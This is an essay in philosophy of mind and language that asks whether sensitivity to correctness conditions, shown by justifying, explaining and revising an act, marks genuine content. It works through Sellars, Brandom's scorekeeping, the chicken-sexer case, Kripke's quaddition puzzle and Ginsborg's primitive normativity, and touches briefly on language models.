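# Does being able to justify, explain and revise an act show that it has content? The test of sensitivity to correctness conditions

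## What the test says and the terms it needs

According to one proposal in the philosophy of mind and language, a statement, an answer or a chess move has content of its own only if the agent is sensitive to the conditions under which it would be correct. The agent shows this sensitivity by being able, afterwards, to give reasons for the act, say what it means, and take it back if it turns out to be wrong. The proposal is meant to distinguish someone who means something from a person, an animal or a device that merely produces the right sounds or marks.

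Two pupils, Nora and Tom, are asked in a school exam whether 91 is a prime number, and both correctly write "No". Nora worked it out. Tom has forgotten what a prime number is and copied the word from her paper. The teacher can't tell the written answers apart, but she can if she questions the pupils. Nora can explain that 91 is 7 times 13, and that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. If someone showed her a mistake in the multiplication, she would check whether her answer was still right. Tom can only say where he got the word, and he would have written "Yes" if Nora had.

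If Nora is good at arithmetic, Tom will usually be right this way. That makes him a reliable responder, meaning something that regularly gives the right response to a stimulus, whether or not it understands the response. His "No" also means something to the teacher, who marks it correct. The dispute is over whether, as *his* answer, it means anything about 91.

### Aboutness, content and correctness

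In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the weather is rainy today, for example, is about today's weather (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*). An iceberg is not about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). The word has no special connection with doing things on purpose. An intention is one intentional state among many, including beliefs, hopes, love and hatred (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*).

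The content of a thought or statement is what it represents, usually stated in a clause beginning with "that": that it is raining, that Paris is crowded. Knowing what a thought is about is not enough to know its content, since two people can both be thinking about Paris while one thinks that it is crowded and the other that it is expensive. In *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, Steiner (2019) treats a state's being directed at an object and its having a content as two different properties, because theories of meaning often equate them. The object also does not have to exist. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a worshipper of Poseidon and a child who believes in Santa Claus have different beliefs, although neither Poseidon nor Santa Claus exists.

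An act with content can be right or wrong, and its correctness conditions are the circumstances in which it would be right. The belief that it is raining is correct if it is raining, and so is the statement "It is raining". We don't call a chess move true, but moving a bishop in a game has a significance, such as attacking a knight, that the same physical movement lacks outside a game. The move is correct, in the minimal sense, if the rules permit it, whether or not it is good.

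What counts as correct depends on the kind of act as well as its content. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses imagining as an example. The standard for belief is truth, so it is a mistake to believe that it is raining on a dry day, but not to imagine that it is.

Even for plain statements, "correct" can mean that the words are used properly or that what is said is true. Someone who hears a garden sprinkler against the window and says "It's raining" has used the words properly but said something false. Someone who thinks "raining" means "windy" misuses the word but may, on a wet and windy day, say something true by luck. Millar warns in *How Meaning Might Be Normative* that two quite different types of correctness in the use of a term are easily conflated. The condition relevant to the test is truth for a statement and legality for a chess move.

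### Content of one's own

Original intentionality is content that a thing has in its own right. On the familiar view, people's thoughts have it, while books, maps and road signs have only derived content, which they get from people. Nobody supposes that a printed encyclopedia understands history, for example. Its sentences have content because people who know about Napoleon wrote them and other people read them for their own purposes.

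Dennett and Haugeland extend this view to machines in small steps. Suppose somebody loads the encyclopedia into a computer and turns the index into a question-answering system. A naive user might think a person was answering, but the system is still a tool for consulting an encyclopedia. Some of a chess computer's internal states stand for positions on the board, and it even has a goal of sorts, to win. Most people still want to call all of this derived. Dennett and Haugeland describe this line of thought as a persuasive theme and not really an argument. That seems fair, because none of the steps proves that an artefact could never have content in its own right.

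Their most useful example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, which its owners take to mean that a genuine quarter has gone in. Sometimes a metal slug produces the same state, and the owners count that as a mistake. Suppose somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where for some years standard vending machines could not distinguish the quarter-balboa from a U.S. quarter. There, quarter-balboas count as genuine and American quarters count as slugs. The mechanism is the same, but different states count as errors because the machine's users have a different purpose for it.

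*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) says that Daniel Dennett appears to argue that people, too, have only derived intentionality, but replies that he does not establish this for the contents of thoughts. If Dennett is right, "content of its own" cannot mean content with no outside source, so a defender of the test must mean something more modest. They could reasonably mean that the agent, rather than a user or bystander, keeps the act in line with its correctness conditions. Nora does this with her answer, whereas the drinks machine relies on its owner to do it.

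### The test, stated

Let S be an agent, A an act of S's, and C a circumstance. A has content of S's own when:

1. A has the correctness condition C: it is right if C holds and wrong if C fails.
2. S would withhold A, or withdraw it, on learning that C fails.
3. S can show this by justifying A (giving reasons to think that C holds), explaining A (saying what it means or how S reached it) and revising A (putting something better in its place).

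Sensitivity to correctness conditions is the disposition to perform, withhold, defend or withdraw an act according to whether its correctness conditions hold. A chess player shows it when she moves a knight, hears her opponent object that the move exposes her king to a rook, and sees that he is right. She takes the knight back, moves something else, and can say what was wrong with the first move. A toddler who happens to push a bishop along a clear diagonal does something the rules permit, but the rules make no difference to where the bishop goes.

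Some philosophers would treat condition 1 as sufficient for content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes a realist position on which having content consists in having, or determining, objective conditions of truth or correctness, whatever anyone judges. A sentence in an encyclopedia has such conditions, even if only derivatively. Most of the controversy is about the remaining conditions, which concern the agent.

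Condition 2, taken literally, gives the wrong result for liars. A man who knows that the last train leaves at eight may tell a rival that it leaves at nine. He knows the statement is false but makes it anyway, because he wants to mislead the rival. Yet the lie has a definite content, or it would deceive nobody. Stubborn people raise a similar difficulty, because they keep defending a statement long after the timetable has proved it false, and they still mean what they say.

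There are two ways to repair the condition. One restricts it to sincere acts in suitable circumstances, where the agent is paying attention and isn't too proud to back down. The other replaces what the agent *would* do with what the agent is *bound* to do, which is a commitment. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* explains the difference well: a person can often fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, but a disposition that never shows itself in suitable circumstances probably isn't there. On the second version, the liar and the stubborn man ought to withdraw their statements, and the statements keep their content even if they don't. However, we can't simply observe what somebody is bound to do, and we need an account of what binds them. The restricted disposition is easier to check, so it makes the better working version. But "learning" and "sincere" already describe an agent whose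 states have content, which gives rise to the charge of circularity.

The word "when" in the statement of the test covers two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that sensitivity is *necessary* for content, so an agent without it has no content of its own, however apt its behaviour. A creature that plainly had beliefs but could give no reasons for any of them would refute this claim. The second is that sensitivity is *sufficient* for content, so any agent with it has content of its own. A system that could defend its replies under any questioning but still meant nothing by them would refute this claim. Much of the argument about the test goes wrong because someone gives a counterexample to one claim and draws a conclusion about the other.

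The connection between sensitivity to correctness conditions and content can be read in two ways. On the constitutive reading, having content consists in being sensitive to correctness conditions. Sensitivity is then both necessary and sufficient for content, or only necessary if it is one ingredient among several, as being unmarried is one part of being a bachelor. On the evidential reading, sensitivity is a sign of content, as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acid. The paper doesn't make the liquid acidic, and a faulty strip can give the wrong result. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for large AI models, separating the question of what understanding is from the question of how anyone could reliably determine that a model has it.

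The evidential reading is much easier to accept, partly because it is compatible with almost any theory of what content is. But on this reading, how much a pass counts depends on who passes. A pass is strong evidence only if agents with content are far more likely to pass than agents without it, that is, if the ratio P(pass | content) / P(pass | no content) is large. The ratio is probably large for schoolchildren, since few of them memorise reasons for things they don't understand. For a system trained on millions of written justifications, nobody has a good estimate of P(pass | no content).

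### From the road to Larisa to the space of reasons

The test has no single inventor. It is a position put together from several philosophers' remarks, and the oldest of them concern knowledge.

In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates imagines a man who has never been to the town of Larisa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there. He will guide travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more highly than correct opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions are fine possessions while they stay, he says, but they tend to leave until a person ties them down by reasoning out the cause, and then they become knowledge. He adds that the difference between right opinion and knowledge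 is one of the few things he would claim to know.

The dialogue then turns to successful statesmen who lack this tie. Themistocles and others like him guided Athens well but could not make others like themselves, which Socrates takes as a sign that they worked by good opinion and not by knowledge. He groups them with soothsayers and prophets, who say many true things while, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation, "knowing nought of what they say". That phrase can mean that the soothsayer does not know whether his words are true, or that he does not know what they mean. The test needs the second sense, but Plato's argument supports only the first. The man on the road to Larisa is also an awkward precedent for the constitutive reading, since he has no reasons and yet has an opinion with a clear content, namely that this is the road.

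In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asks what would make "This is green" an expression of knowledge when someone says it while looking at something green. One answer is that the speaker tends to say it when, and only when, a green thing is in view under standard conditions. Sellars links this answer to what an earlier critic had called the "thermometer view", and he thinks it is inadequate as it stands. Such a speaker follows a rule only in the sense of exhibiting a regularity, and if that were enough, thunder would be following a rule when it comes after lightning. In genuine rule-following, the agent acts partly because they know or believe that the circumstances are of a certain kind.

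Sellars then sets two hurdles. First, the report must have authority, which it has because a listener can infer from it that something green is there. A good thermometer would clear this hurdle. Second, and decisively for Sellars, the speaker must *recognise* that authority. To do so, she has to know that remarks of this sort, in standard conditions, are reliable signs of green things. So nobody can know one fact by observation without knowing many others, and Sellars sees that this invites a charge of regress. He concludes that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than to describe it empirically. In that space, people justify their statements and are able to do so when asked. A few pages later he adds revision to justification, saying that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and can put any claim in jeopardy, though never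 all of them together.

All this is still about knowing. Sellars (1962) moves more clearly to content in a later essay, *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, where he writes that the ability to think just is the ability to judge one's own thoughts "by standards of correctness, of relevance, of evidence". He also says that conceptual thinking can occur only within a framework in which people can criticise, support and refute it. This is the closest Sellars comes to the constitutive reading. It is a much stronger claim than the one about green, because it makes even thinking depend on an ability to evaluate thoughts. A person who lacks the reasons needed to *know* that something is green might still *think* that it is green.

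Other philosophers supplied further parts of the test. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, observed that when we say people know how to play chess or to argue, we partly mean that they tend to do it correctly or efficiently. Millar likewise treats grasping a predicate's meaning as a practical ability to use the term correctly, so someone can use a word faultlessly and still be very bad at defining it. John Haugeland, late in his career, held that genuine thought requires a commitment to shared ways of understanding things and a readiness to revise or reject them. Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on Sellars's idea that speakers give and ask for reasons.

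### Why anyone would accept it

One attraction of the test is that it makes room for error. An account of content has to explain the difference between getting something wrong and merely doing something else. The drinks machine shows how hard this is, because its mistakes are mistakes only relative to what people want from it. Josefa Toribio distinguishes "mindless misrepresentation", where a system is working as it should and cannot be held responsible for its mistake, from "cognitive error", where it can. When the machine accepts a well-made slug, that is mindless misrepresentation. When Nora finds a slip in her multiplication and crosses out the answer, she treats the mistake as hers, by a standard she was already applying. Making room for error gives the test an advantage over the thermometer view, although theories that ground content in a device's biological or designed function are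 also meant to explain error, without mentioning reasons.

The test also separates understanding from copying, and Tom's case shows why it has to check more than one ability. Suppose the teacher presses him and he says that Nora is nearly always right. That is a reason to think his answer is correct, and if he then learned that Nora had guessed, he might well cross it out. So Tom can, in a way, justify and revise his answer without any idea of what a prime number is. An examiner who asked only for reasons would pass him, but he cannot explain his answer, because he cannot say what 91 would have to be like for "No" to be wrong.

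The third attraction is practical, since a teacher or chess opponent can apply the test by asking questions and judging the replies, without looking inside anyone's head. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same procedure to artificial systems. It treats "What was that output about?" as another question for the system, whose answer can be checked for correctness like any other. It does not address whether anything in the underlying mechanism is about the world. Someone who accepts only the evidential reading will say that this excluded question is the one that matters. On the constitutive reading, there may be nothing further to find out after thorough enough questioning. Language models are now the artificial systems most often questioned in this way.

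A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. It takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Its developers train it by adjusting the settings until its predictions fit a huge collection of documents. During this training it has access only to the text, with no direct evidence of what the writers had in mind, as Andreas points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). The developers usually then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its replies or on problems whose answers a program can check, so that it gives useful or correct answers more often.

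## A parrot that says "red"

A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. If the parrot and Lena, a seven-year-old who knows her colours, are shown a tomato, a lime and a toy fire engine, both will say "That's red" at the tomato and the fire engine and stay quiet at the lime. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, asks what the difference is between such a parrot and a human who makes the same report. Wanderer, in *Parrots*, notes that Brandom has used this question several times to introduce his conception of mind and language.

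Lena and the parrot both respond reliably, and so does a thermometer whose needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Brandom argues that only Lena understands the word "red", because only she can tell what follows from calling something red and what would be evidence for it. The parrot just makes a noise when it sees red things. Lena knows that if the fire engine is red then it is coloured, and that it can't also be green all over. From the next room, she could find out its colour by coming to look or by asking someone who had looked.

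A trainer could get the bird to squawk "coloured" after "red", but that would only add a second noise. To treat "red" as a reason for "coloured", the bird would also have to stop relying on "coloured" when "red" turned out to be wrong and nothing else supported it. Brandom asks for a rough practical mastery of such connections and doesn't say how many are enough, so there is no sharp point at which a parrot would start making claims as its training improved. This is a weak objection to his view, because children don't start at a sharp point either.

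In his other example, a toddler of twenty months walks into the living room and says, quite clearly, "The house is on fire." Brandom thinks the toddler is not claiming that the house is on fire, though his seven-year-old sister would be if she made the same noises. She knows that a fire would put the family in danger, that they should get out, and that smoke and flames in the kitchen would be evidence for what she says. The toddler doesn't know what he would be committing himself to. His parents may still run to the kitchen, as they would for a smoke alarm, but it would be odd to hold him to his words afterwards.

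Sellars comes to a similar view by asking what gives the word "red" its meaning. For him, saying that the German word "rot" means red conveys that "rot" plays the same role in German as "red" plays in English, even though the statement seems to report a link between a word and a colour. He grants that "rot" could not mean red if German speakers didn't associate it with red things, but its role may be far more complicated than that association, so understanding the word may take a great deal of other knowledge. He rejects the idea that "red" means red because it has the grammar of a predicate and people tend to say it in front of red things, which he sees as another form of the thermometer view.

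### How Brandom's account works

The step from "It's red" to "It's coloured" is a material inference, one that is good because of what the words mean and not because of its logical form. It is simpler to say that Lena can make this inference than to say, as some philosophers would, that she must be relying on an unspoken premise, "If it's red, it's coloured." She would still need the ability to get from that premise to the conclusion, and adding more premises would never supply that ability. On Brandom's view, the word "if" later lets her state a connection that she has already been using.

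A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment. The speaker is entitled to that commitment if they have the right to make the claim, usually because they have good reasons for it. Brandom sets two requirements for commitments with conceptual content. It must be possible to ask whether the speaker is entitled to the commitment, and one commitment must be able to inherit its entitlement from another. So a claim can both need reasons and serve as a reason.

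Some inferences pass on commitment. If Lena says that a ball is red, she is committed to its being coloured, even if she never thinks about it. Weaker inferences pass on only entitlement. If the ball looks red to her, she has some right to say that it is red, but she can admit that it looks red without saying that it is, perhaps because the light is poor.

Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A muddled person can still be committed to both. Incompatibility also yields a definition of entailment. Let Inc(p) be the set of claims incompatible with p. Then:

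p entails q when Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p).

p entails q when everything that rules out q also rules out p. "The ball is colourless" rules out both "The ball is coloured" and "The ball is red", but "The ball is green all over" rules out only "The ball is red". So the definition gives the right result, without mentioning truth, that being red entails being coloured but not the other way round.

Scorekeeping is how participants in a conversation track one another's commitments and entitlements. Each keeps a record of the others, usually without noticing, and updates it when one of them speaks. Linglib, a library of formalised theories of language, models this with one scorecard for each pair of participants, so two people can have different records of the same speaker. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when she asserts it without evidence, or entitled without being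 committed, as when she has the evidence but has never made the claim.

Brandom holds that there would be no commitments or entitlements if people did not treat one another as having them. Scorekeeping therefore has a great deal to explain, and MacFarlane doubts that it can be understood independently of content, as the programme, which *Normativity* describes as reductive, seems to require.

### A claim made, challenged, defended, refuted and withdrawn

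Lena and her cousin Omar are putting balls back into their boxes in a shed lit by a red lamp. Their aunt is listening, and she made the record below.

1. Lena picks up a ball and claims that it is red.
2. Omar challenges her by pointing out that the label on its box says "yellow".
3. Lena defends her claim. The labels are no guide, she says, because this morning the blue ball was in a box marked "green".
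4. Omar carries the ball into the daylight, where all three of them can see it, and says that it is yellow all over.
5. Lena withdraws her claim. The ball is yellow, she says, and the lamp made it look red.

| After the move | Lena is committed to | Lena is entitled to | Omar is committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The ball is red; it is coloured | Both | Nothing yet |
| 2. Challenge | The ball is red; it is coloured | It is coloured | The label says "yellow" |
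| 3. Defence | The ball is red; it is coloured; the blue ball was in the wrong box | All three | The label says "yellow" |
| 4. Refutation | The ball is red; it is coloured; the blue ball was in the wrong box | It is coloured; the blue ball was in the wrong box | The label says "yellow"; the ball is yellow; it is coloured |
| 5. Withdrawal | The ball is yellow; it is coloured; the blue ball was in the wrong box; the lamp made the ball look red | All four | The label says "yellow"; the ball is yellow; it is coloured |

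At the start, the aunt takes Lena at her word, since seven-year-olds are usually right about colours. Omar may now repeat the claim on Lena's authority and send anyone who doubts it to her. He is entitled to say that the ball is red, although he hasn't said so.

Omar's challenge removes Lena's entitlement to "red" but not her commitment to it. If it removed the commitment too, she would have nothing to defend. She remains entitled to "coloured", because the ball is coloured whether she or the label is right.

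In the aunt's judgement, Lena's defence restores her entitlement to "red" by weakening the inference from the label to the ball. Omar may disagree. If he suspects Lena of inventing the story about the blue ball, he will still record her as not entitled to "red".

In the daylight, the incompatibility between "red" and "yellow all over" means only that they can't both be correct. The aunt strikes out "red" because she trusts colour reports made in daylight more than those made under a red lamp. Lena's commitment stays on the record until she takes it back.

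When Lena does withdraw "red", she keeps "It is coloured", which now rests on "yellow", and she keeps what she said about the blue ball. The parrot would squawk "red" in the shed and fall silent outside. Its behaviour changes as neatly as hers, but it doesn't take anything back, since its silence has no bearing on the earlier squawk. If someone carried the ball back under the lamp, the parrot would presumably squawk "red" again, whereas Lena would not say it again because she has learned about the lamp.

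### From keeping score to a theory of content

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom takes up the logician Gottlob Frege's idea that conceptual content is what matters to the correctness of inferences, and he identifies the content of a state or an expression with its inferential role. The content of "The ball is red" is the difference that asserting it makes to the score: what else it commits the speaker to, what it rules out, and what would entitle her to it.

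This is a detailed version of the constitutive reading of the test. Lena justifies her claim by citing something that would entitle her to it. She explains it by saying what follows from it and what it excludes, and she revises it when she accepts something incompatible with it. If content is inferential role, then grasping the claim's content is using the claim properly in reasoning.

A speaker can have good reasons for a statement that is false. Brandom himself distinguishes two ways an assertion can be correct. The speaker may have done everything the rules require before making it, or things may be as she says they are. After Lena defended her claim, it was correct by the first standard but wrong by the second, because the ball was yellow. A theory that covered only who is entitled to which claims would not account for her mistake.

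To deal with this, Brandom brings in the scorekeeper's own commitments. If you are in a dark room and seem to see a candle ten feet away, I may know that you are looking into a mirror and that there is no candle behind it. I can then count you as committed to there being a candle there, and as entitled to say so, without saying it myself. For Brandom, calling your belief true just is taking on the same commitment. To say that you *know* there is a candle, I have to attribute both the commitment and the entitlement to you and endorse the claim myself. This explains how a person can treat a well-supported belief as false. It is less clear that it explains what it is for the belief to *be* false when nobody has noticed the mirror. Brandom thinks that comparing and correcting one another's commitments makes it possible for them to answer to how things are. A realist about truth will say that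 the comparing helps only because there was already a fact about the candle.

Inferential role can distinguish contents that reliable response cannot. Suppose the trainer had used only tomatoes, and every red one was ripe and every green one unripe. The parrot's noise would then go with ripeness as reliably as with redness, and its record of successes wouldn't settle whether it meant "red", "ripe" or neither. Two children who had learned "red" and "ripe" from the same tomatoes would be easy to tell apart, because one would say that the tomato was the same colour as the fire engine, and the other that it was ready to eat and couldn't have been picked too early. Inferential role also covers words that have no matching stimulus. Nobody can show a pupil a prime number or an extinct bird, but people can learn what follows from calling something prime or extinct.

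This is an advantage only over bare reliability, since theories that ground content in a device's function have their own ways of distinguishing "red" from "ripe". The inferential theory also has a difficulty. A paint chemist draws hundreds of inferences from "It's red" that Lena has never heard of. If the content of a person's words depended on all the inferences she would draw, the chemist and Lena could hardly ever mean the same thing. Brandom avoids this by making content depend on which inferences are *proper*, regardless of who draws them. Lena then needs to master only enough of the word's inferential role to count as making the claim. The drawback is that what she says has consequences well beyond anything she could explain.

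### The chicken-sexer who can't say how she knows

Hatcheries employ people to sort newly hatched chicks by sex. In the version that philosophers discuss, an expert sorter picks up a chick and says "Male". She is nearly always right, but she doesn't know how she does it and can't give reasons for her answer. (Working sexers can usually say more than this, but the argument only requires someone who can't.) Yet it seems clear that she means what she says, and many philosophers would add that she knows the chick is male. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say how.

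An experienced sorter could at least appeal to her record. A trainee is a harder case if her accuracy has become excellent but her supervisor hasn't yet shown her the results. On Sellars's account, her reports don't yet express knowledge, because she doesn't know that they are reliable. Once she can remember enough past cases to support her reliability, her new reports can express knowledge. Her earlier reports need not have been knowledge when she made them, which is how Sellars avoids a regress of earlier and earlier observations.

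Brandom thinks Sellars demands too much. He agrees with philosophers who base knowledge on reliability that "one can be justified without being able to justify". The trainee's entitlement can come from her supervisor, who has seen the results and accepts an inference of the form:

If S judges by looking that a chick is male, then it is probably male.

Because the trainee is reliable, the supervisor can send the chick to the males' crate and say that she knows its sex. Somebody has to be able to give her reliability as a reason, but it can be the person who credits her with knowledge rather than the trainee herself. Brandom objects that the more extreme reliability theorists notice that reasons don't matter in a few cases like this one and conclude that they needn't matter anywhere. If nobody ever asked for or gave a reason, there would be no claims for the sorters' reliability to support.

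An entitlement that others supply can't be what separates the trainee from the parrot, because the parrot's owner can accept the same kind of inference: if the bird squawks "red", there is probably something red in front of it. The owner could use it to sort tomatoes successfully. Brandom therefore has to fall back on understanding, where the two do differ. The trainee knows that a male chick won't grow up to lay eggs, that it can't also be female, and that an egg would prove her wrong. Although she can't justify this particular judgement, she knows what sort of thing would justify it.

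John McDowell, whose paper Brandom was discussing, would disagree, because he thinks a person's standing in the space of reasons has to be available to her and can't consist in something only other people can see. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, divides McDowell's objections to Brandom into those about meaning and those about knowledge, and finds serious difficulty in the ones about knowledge. Even if Brandom is right about knowledge, he has shown only that the trainee can know the chick's sex. Whether she means anything by "Male" depends on what she can do with the word.

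His reply therefore means dropping part of the test's third condition, under which the agent shows her sensitivity by justifying the act. The trainee can't justify "Male", so she fails this condition, though she plainly means what she says. A defender could weaken it to require only that the agent can tell what would count for or against the act, even if she has no such reason to offer. An examiner would then learn more from asking "What would show that you were wrong?" than from asking "How do you know?" The trainee can't say how she knows, but she can say that she would be wrong if it laid an egg.

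## Adding 68 and 57, and the charge of circularity

The chicken-sexer could say that an egg would prove her wrong about a chick. That tells us what she means by "male" only if we know what she means by "egg", and we can ask what she means by that word too. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same kind of question about simple arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where a sceptic argues that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke doesn't endorse the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. He presents it as a problem that struck him when he read Wittgenstein.

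Suppose that Ruth, a pupil, has never added a number larger than 56. Her teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she writes 125. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but asks what shows that Ruth has been using "+" to mean addition. Perhaps she has been using it to mean quaddition, or "quus" for short:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

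| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 and 31 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If Ruth meant quaddition and wants to go on using "+" in the same way, she should have written 5. Her past answers can't show whether she meant addition or quaddition, because the two functions give different results only for numbers she had never added.

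Ruth will probably reply that she was following a rule. To add two numbers, she says, you make a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count them all. Kripke's sceptic can answer that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. For such a heap, the right answer is 5. Ruth has never counted one, so her past counting fits both words. She can explain "count" in other words, but the sceptic can reinterpret those as well.

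The sceptic lets Ruth recall everything she has ever thought and done, and claims that even an omniscient being would find nothing there that made it true that she meant addition. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what she meant, and the same argument applies to what she means now. Kripke calls the quaddition hypothesis "absolutely wild" and the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Hardly anyone believes that Ruth meant quaddition, but it is hard to say what makes it false that she did.

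The example raises three charges against the constitutive reading of the test. The regress charge is that Ruth's justification is itself an act with content, so it needs a justification too. The circularity charge is that she can't be sensitive to the correctness condition of "125" unless something has already fixed what that condition is. The indeterminacy charge is that her dispositions, including those to defend and correct her answers, fit several correctness conditions equally well. A reply to one charge may not answer the others. If justifications could stop somewhere, for example, there would be no regress, but the last one might still fit both addition and quaddition.

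### Where the reasons stop

On the constitutive reading, Ruth's answer has content only if she can justify it. She does so by saying that 8 and 7 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. But this justification supports her answer only if it has content too, so she must also be able to justify it, and then to justify that second justification. She wouldn't have to talk for ever, since the test requires only the ability. Still, every act in the series would depend on a later one for its content, and it is hard to see how any of them could then have content.

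Wittgenstein responds in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that reasons come to an end in practice. He compares a person who has run out of justifications to someone whose spade has hit bedrock. All that person can say is that this is simply what he does. Ruth can explain why she carried the 1, and she could count on her fingers to show that 8 and 7 make 15. If the teacher then asks why 9 comes after 8, she can only say that this is how people count. She was taught to count that way, and Wittgenstein thinks she needs no further reason. A defender of the test could accept this by requiring reasons for most acts but not for the most basic ones, which would get their content from their place in the practice.

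A parrot has no further reasons either, so it is unclear how Ruth's last step differs from a squawk. Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright both sharpen this difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They start from the idea that to follow a rule is to reason from the rule and the circumstances to what one should do. Boghossian points out that such reasoning is itself rule-following, so it would require further reasoning. Wright points out that the reasoner must already grasp the circumstances, and in the most basic uses of language there may be no earlier grasp to rely on. He concludes that in these cases we "are not really guided by" anything.

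Alexander Miller replies that nothing has to come between accepting a rule and applying it. Ruth can apply the rule for counting directly because she has been trained in a custom of following such rules. Miller seems right that the demand for an extra step produces the regress, and a defender of the test should reject that demand. But he describes the training as training in following rules, and he doesn't think anyone can explain it in more basic terms. His reply therefore doesn't explain what made it training in counting rather than in quounting.

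Brandom's theory removes the regress in another way, by denying that the justification must have content before it can give any to the answer. If the content of a claim is its inferential role, "125" and the reasons for it get their content together, from their connections with one another. Ruth's claims then support one another's content in a circle, which is better than an endless series but invites the charge of circularity.

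### Sensitive to what?

Under the test, Ruth's "125" has content because she would withdraw it if she learned that its correctness condition fails. That condition is that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 if she means addition, or that 125 is what quaddition gives for those numbers if she means quaddition. Ruth can't keep her answer in line with its correctness condition unless it has one, just as nobody can keep to the speed limit on a road that doesn't have one. So it seems that her sensitivity can't give the answer its content. The appeal to learning is also circular, since to learn that 125 is not the sum is to acquire a belief, which has content of its own.

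In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom rejects two simpler views of what makes an act correct. Regulism is the view that an act is correct or incorrect only because of an explicit rule. But people can apply any explicit rule correctly or incorrectly, so regulism would require a further rule for applying it, and so on. Regularism is the view that acting correctly is just conforming to a regular pattern of behaviour. But Ruth's past answers fit many patterns. If she writes 125 she continues the adding pattern, and if she writes 5 she continues the quadding one, so regularism can't explain how either answer could be a mistake.

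Brandom thinks the most basic norms are implicit in practice, because people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect before they can state any rule. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one, though nobody has to be able to state the rule. Scorekeeping, in which speakers treat one another as committed to claims and entitled to them, is a more elaborate practice of this kind. If Brandom is right, Ruth's class could treat "125" as correct without having any beliefs about its content, and its content could then depend on how the class treats the answer.

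Gideon Rosen worries that the scorekeepers' attitudes already have content. If the people outside the hut merely hit whoever comes in without a leaf, there is a regularity in whom they hit, and Brandom has returned to regularism. If they instead hit the intruder because they take him to have done wrong, they have a thought about him, and we need to know what gives *that* thought its content. The same problem arises for classmates who take Ruth to be committed to 125.

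Brandom accepts that his explanation uses normative terms throughout, and claims only that it doesn't use terms for meaning and belief. So he must show that "they treat her as committed" doesn't covertly mean "they believe that she is committed", and the example of the hut doesn't show this. The dispute is still open. At *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* (2025), a conference in Zürich, Rea Golan argued that nobody can reduce linguistic content to behaviour governed by norms. Jaakko Reinikainen argued there that Brandom's case for implicit norms doesn't defeat scepticism about norms in general.

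### A child who counts by twos

Hannah Ginsborg asks less of Ruth than Brandom does. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people, as most children learn to count by ones. The child says "40, 42", and someone asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". She can't say that she was adding two, and may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Even so, she is surprised, and insists that 42 comes next.

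Ginsborg uses the term "primitive normativity" for the kind of appropriateness the child claims for 42. The answer is appropriate to what has gone before, and the child can recognise this without recognising any rule that her answer obeys. A parrot trained to say "green" may have the same sort of natural tendency to continue from its training in a particular way, but Ginsborg says that the child also takes her response to be appropriate. Her training and natural tendencies, rather than this attitude, explain why she says "42".

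Ginsborg then builds an account of meaning from these two elements. Ruth means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, in doing so, takes each answer to be appropriate in light of her earlier uses of "+". If she forgets to carry and writes 115, her answer is a mistake because she has failed to do what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg also holds, contrary to what Kripke's sceptic assumes, that Ruth can say 125 fits her earlier answers without first proving what she meant by them.

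This would change the test a good deal. The child who counts by twos can't justify or explain her answer, but on Ginsborg's account she grasps the rule if she is reliable and takes her answers to be appropriate. The test would then require only a rudimentary sensitivity, which she shows by being surprised at "43".

It also isn't clear that Ginsborg avoids circularity, because taking 42 to be appropriate looks like having a thought with content. She admits that her account presupposes this one attitude and is therefore only partly reductive. She thinks the attitude is a special case, because a person's grasp of appropriateness doesn't seem to depend on going on from past uses of the word "appropriate". This is a fair point against the sceptic's usual method, which starts from past uses, but it leaves the content of the attitude unexplained.

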